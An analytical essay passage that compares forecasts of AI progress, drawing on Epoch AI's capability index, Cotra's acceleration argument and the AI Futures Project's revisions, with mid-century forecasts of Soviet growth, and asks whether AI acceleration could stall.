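The ECI is closer than loss to what people care about, but percentage growth in the ECI, unlike growth in GDP, is meaningless because it depends on the reference scores Epoch AI chose. When economists report that output grew 5%, they mean that the country produced 5% more at a given set of prices. Claude Fable 5 scores 25% higher on the ECI than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the same improvement would be 108% if Epoch AI had set its two reference scores at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150.

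The finding that scores rise about twice as fast as before would still hold after that change, because every gain stays the same number of points. It might not hold on a scale that shrinks the gaps between strong models and stretches those between weak ones. Economists faced a similar problem when they had to choose between ruble and dollar prices to value Soviet output. But both sets of prices came from real economies, which limited how much the choice could change the result. Capability points have no market prices, so the spacing between models depends on the benchmarks and the statistical method.

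Average scores can also hide unreliable work, because a small error rate matters more as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time has about a 5% chance of finishing a 100-step job without a mistake, unless it can correct its errors. Raising its accuracy to 99% per step looks like a small gain on a test, but increases that chance to about 37%. Progress can therefore look slow on a benchmark where scores are already near the maximum, even while the model's usefulness is rising fast. Usefulness can also grow more slowly than scores, if a model's best work keeps improving but its careless mistakes remain.

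### Forecasts that moved in both directions

Samuelson's forecasts assumed constant growth rates, while Cotra's November 2026 extrapolation assumes that the growth rate keeps rising. She starts from METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. If AI already makes researchers about ten times as fast, better AI should speed them up further, so that they produce still better AI sooner. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything.

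A simple sum shows how much such a forecast depends on the rate of acceleration. Suppose that AI improves in equal steps, the first step takes T months, and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the step before. If r is below 1, all the steps together take

T / (1 − r) months

With a first step of six months, the total is one year if each step takes half as long as the last, and five years if each takes 10% less time than the last. If each takes 10% longer, progress slows and the sum has no limit. A small error in the growth rate moved the date in the 1950s overtaking forecasts by a decade, but an error in r can change whether there is a date at all. The evidence for r comes mostly from one doubling of pace at one company. Cotra's word "naive" is a fair warning, though the calculation does show what has to go wrong for progress not to explode.

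The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, has AI taking over AI research during 2027. In December 2025 the group replaced its forecasting model. The new model predicted full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

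In November 2026 they moved their forecasts earlier. All the contributors to the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow things down. Before the update, even the contributor with the earliest forecast gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, something they had come to doubt a year earlier.

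Samuelson always revised his dates later, so in 1980 the predicted Soviet overtaking was still almost as far off as it had been in 1961. A forecaster who keeps revising in one direction should anticipate the next revision and make it immediately. The AI Futures Project did not consistently revise in one direction, and it based each revision on a stated change in the evidence.

This makes the group a better forecaster than Samuelson was on the Soviet Union, but not necessarily a good one. It pushed its forecast back three years and within a year moved it much earlier, which suggests that new evidence can easily overturn its forecasts. Cotra's extrapolation and the November revision both rely on evidence of faster research at a single company, so they shouldn't count as two independent forecasts. Nobody can yet score their predictions for 2027.

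### Whether acceleration rules out a stall

Soviet growth was fast when forecasters extrapolated it, but it was not accelerating. By Ofer's figures, it was slower in the 1960s than in the 1950s, and it slowed much more in the early 1970s. Someone who recalculated the growth rate every few years would have seen it falling long before the economy nearly stopped growing.

The same check on AI has so far found no sign of the gradual decline that the Soviet Union showed in the 1960s. In Epoch AI's data, the record ECI score rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025 and 162.5 in June 2026, which is about 15 points a year in both periods. By the end of November, Ivanov was quoting Epoch AI's trend as 16.6 points.

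They also show no second acceleration among the best models up to June 2026. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer looked at each company's record scores separately. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If the speed-up from AI research had added to the one from reasoning, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not. Anthropic's speed-up may simply be the same benefit from reinforcement learning, a year or so later.

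METR thinks AI's help with research explains most of Anthropic's faster progress, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Anthropic may instead have made a delayed switch to a better way of training, and future data should help distinguish the two explanations. If the switch explains the faster progress, Anthropic's line should stay straight at the new slope, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper unless a shortage of compute prevents it.

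Even a real acceleration can be followed by a slowdown. South Korea's growth sped up in 1982. Its output per head rose 8.4% a year until 1991, then grew about half as fast. Someone checking the trend in 1985 would have seen growth that was fast and had recently sped up, with no sign of the coming slowdown.

AI companies may have had a similar temporary advantage. While reinforcement learning used only a small part of their training compute, they could increase it many times over without buying more chips. Once it takes up a large part, it can grow only about as fast as their total compute. All of the acceleration since 2024 also happened while companies were rapidly increasing their spending. This acceleration is good evidence that diminishing returns have not yet slowed AI, but it can't show what would happen if spending levelled off. Nesov's forecast of slower growth in compute after 2028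 is still untested.
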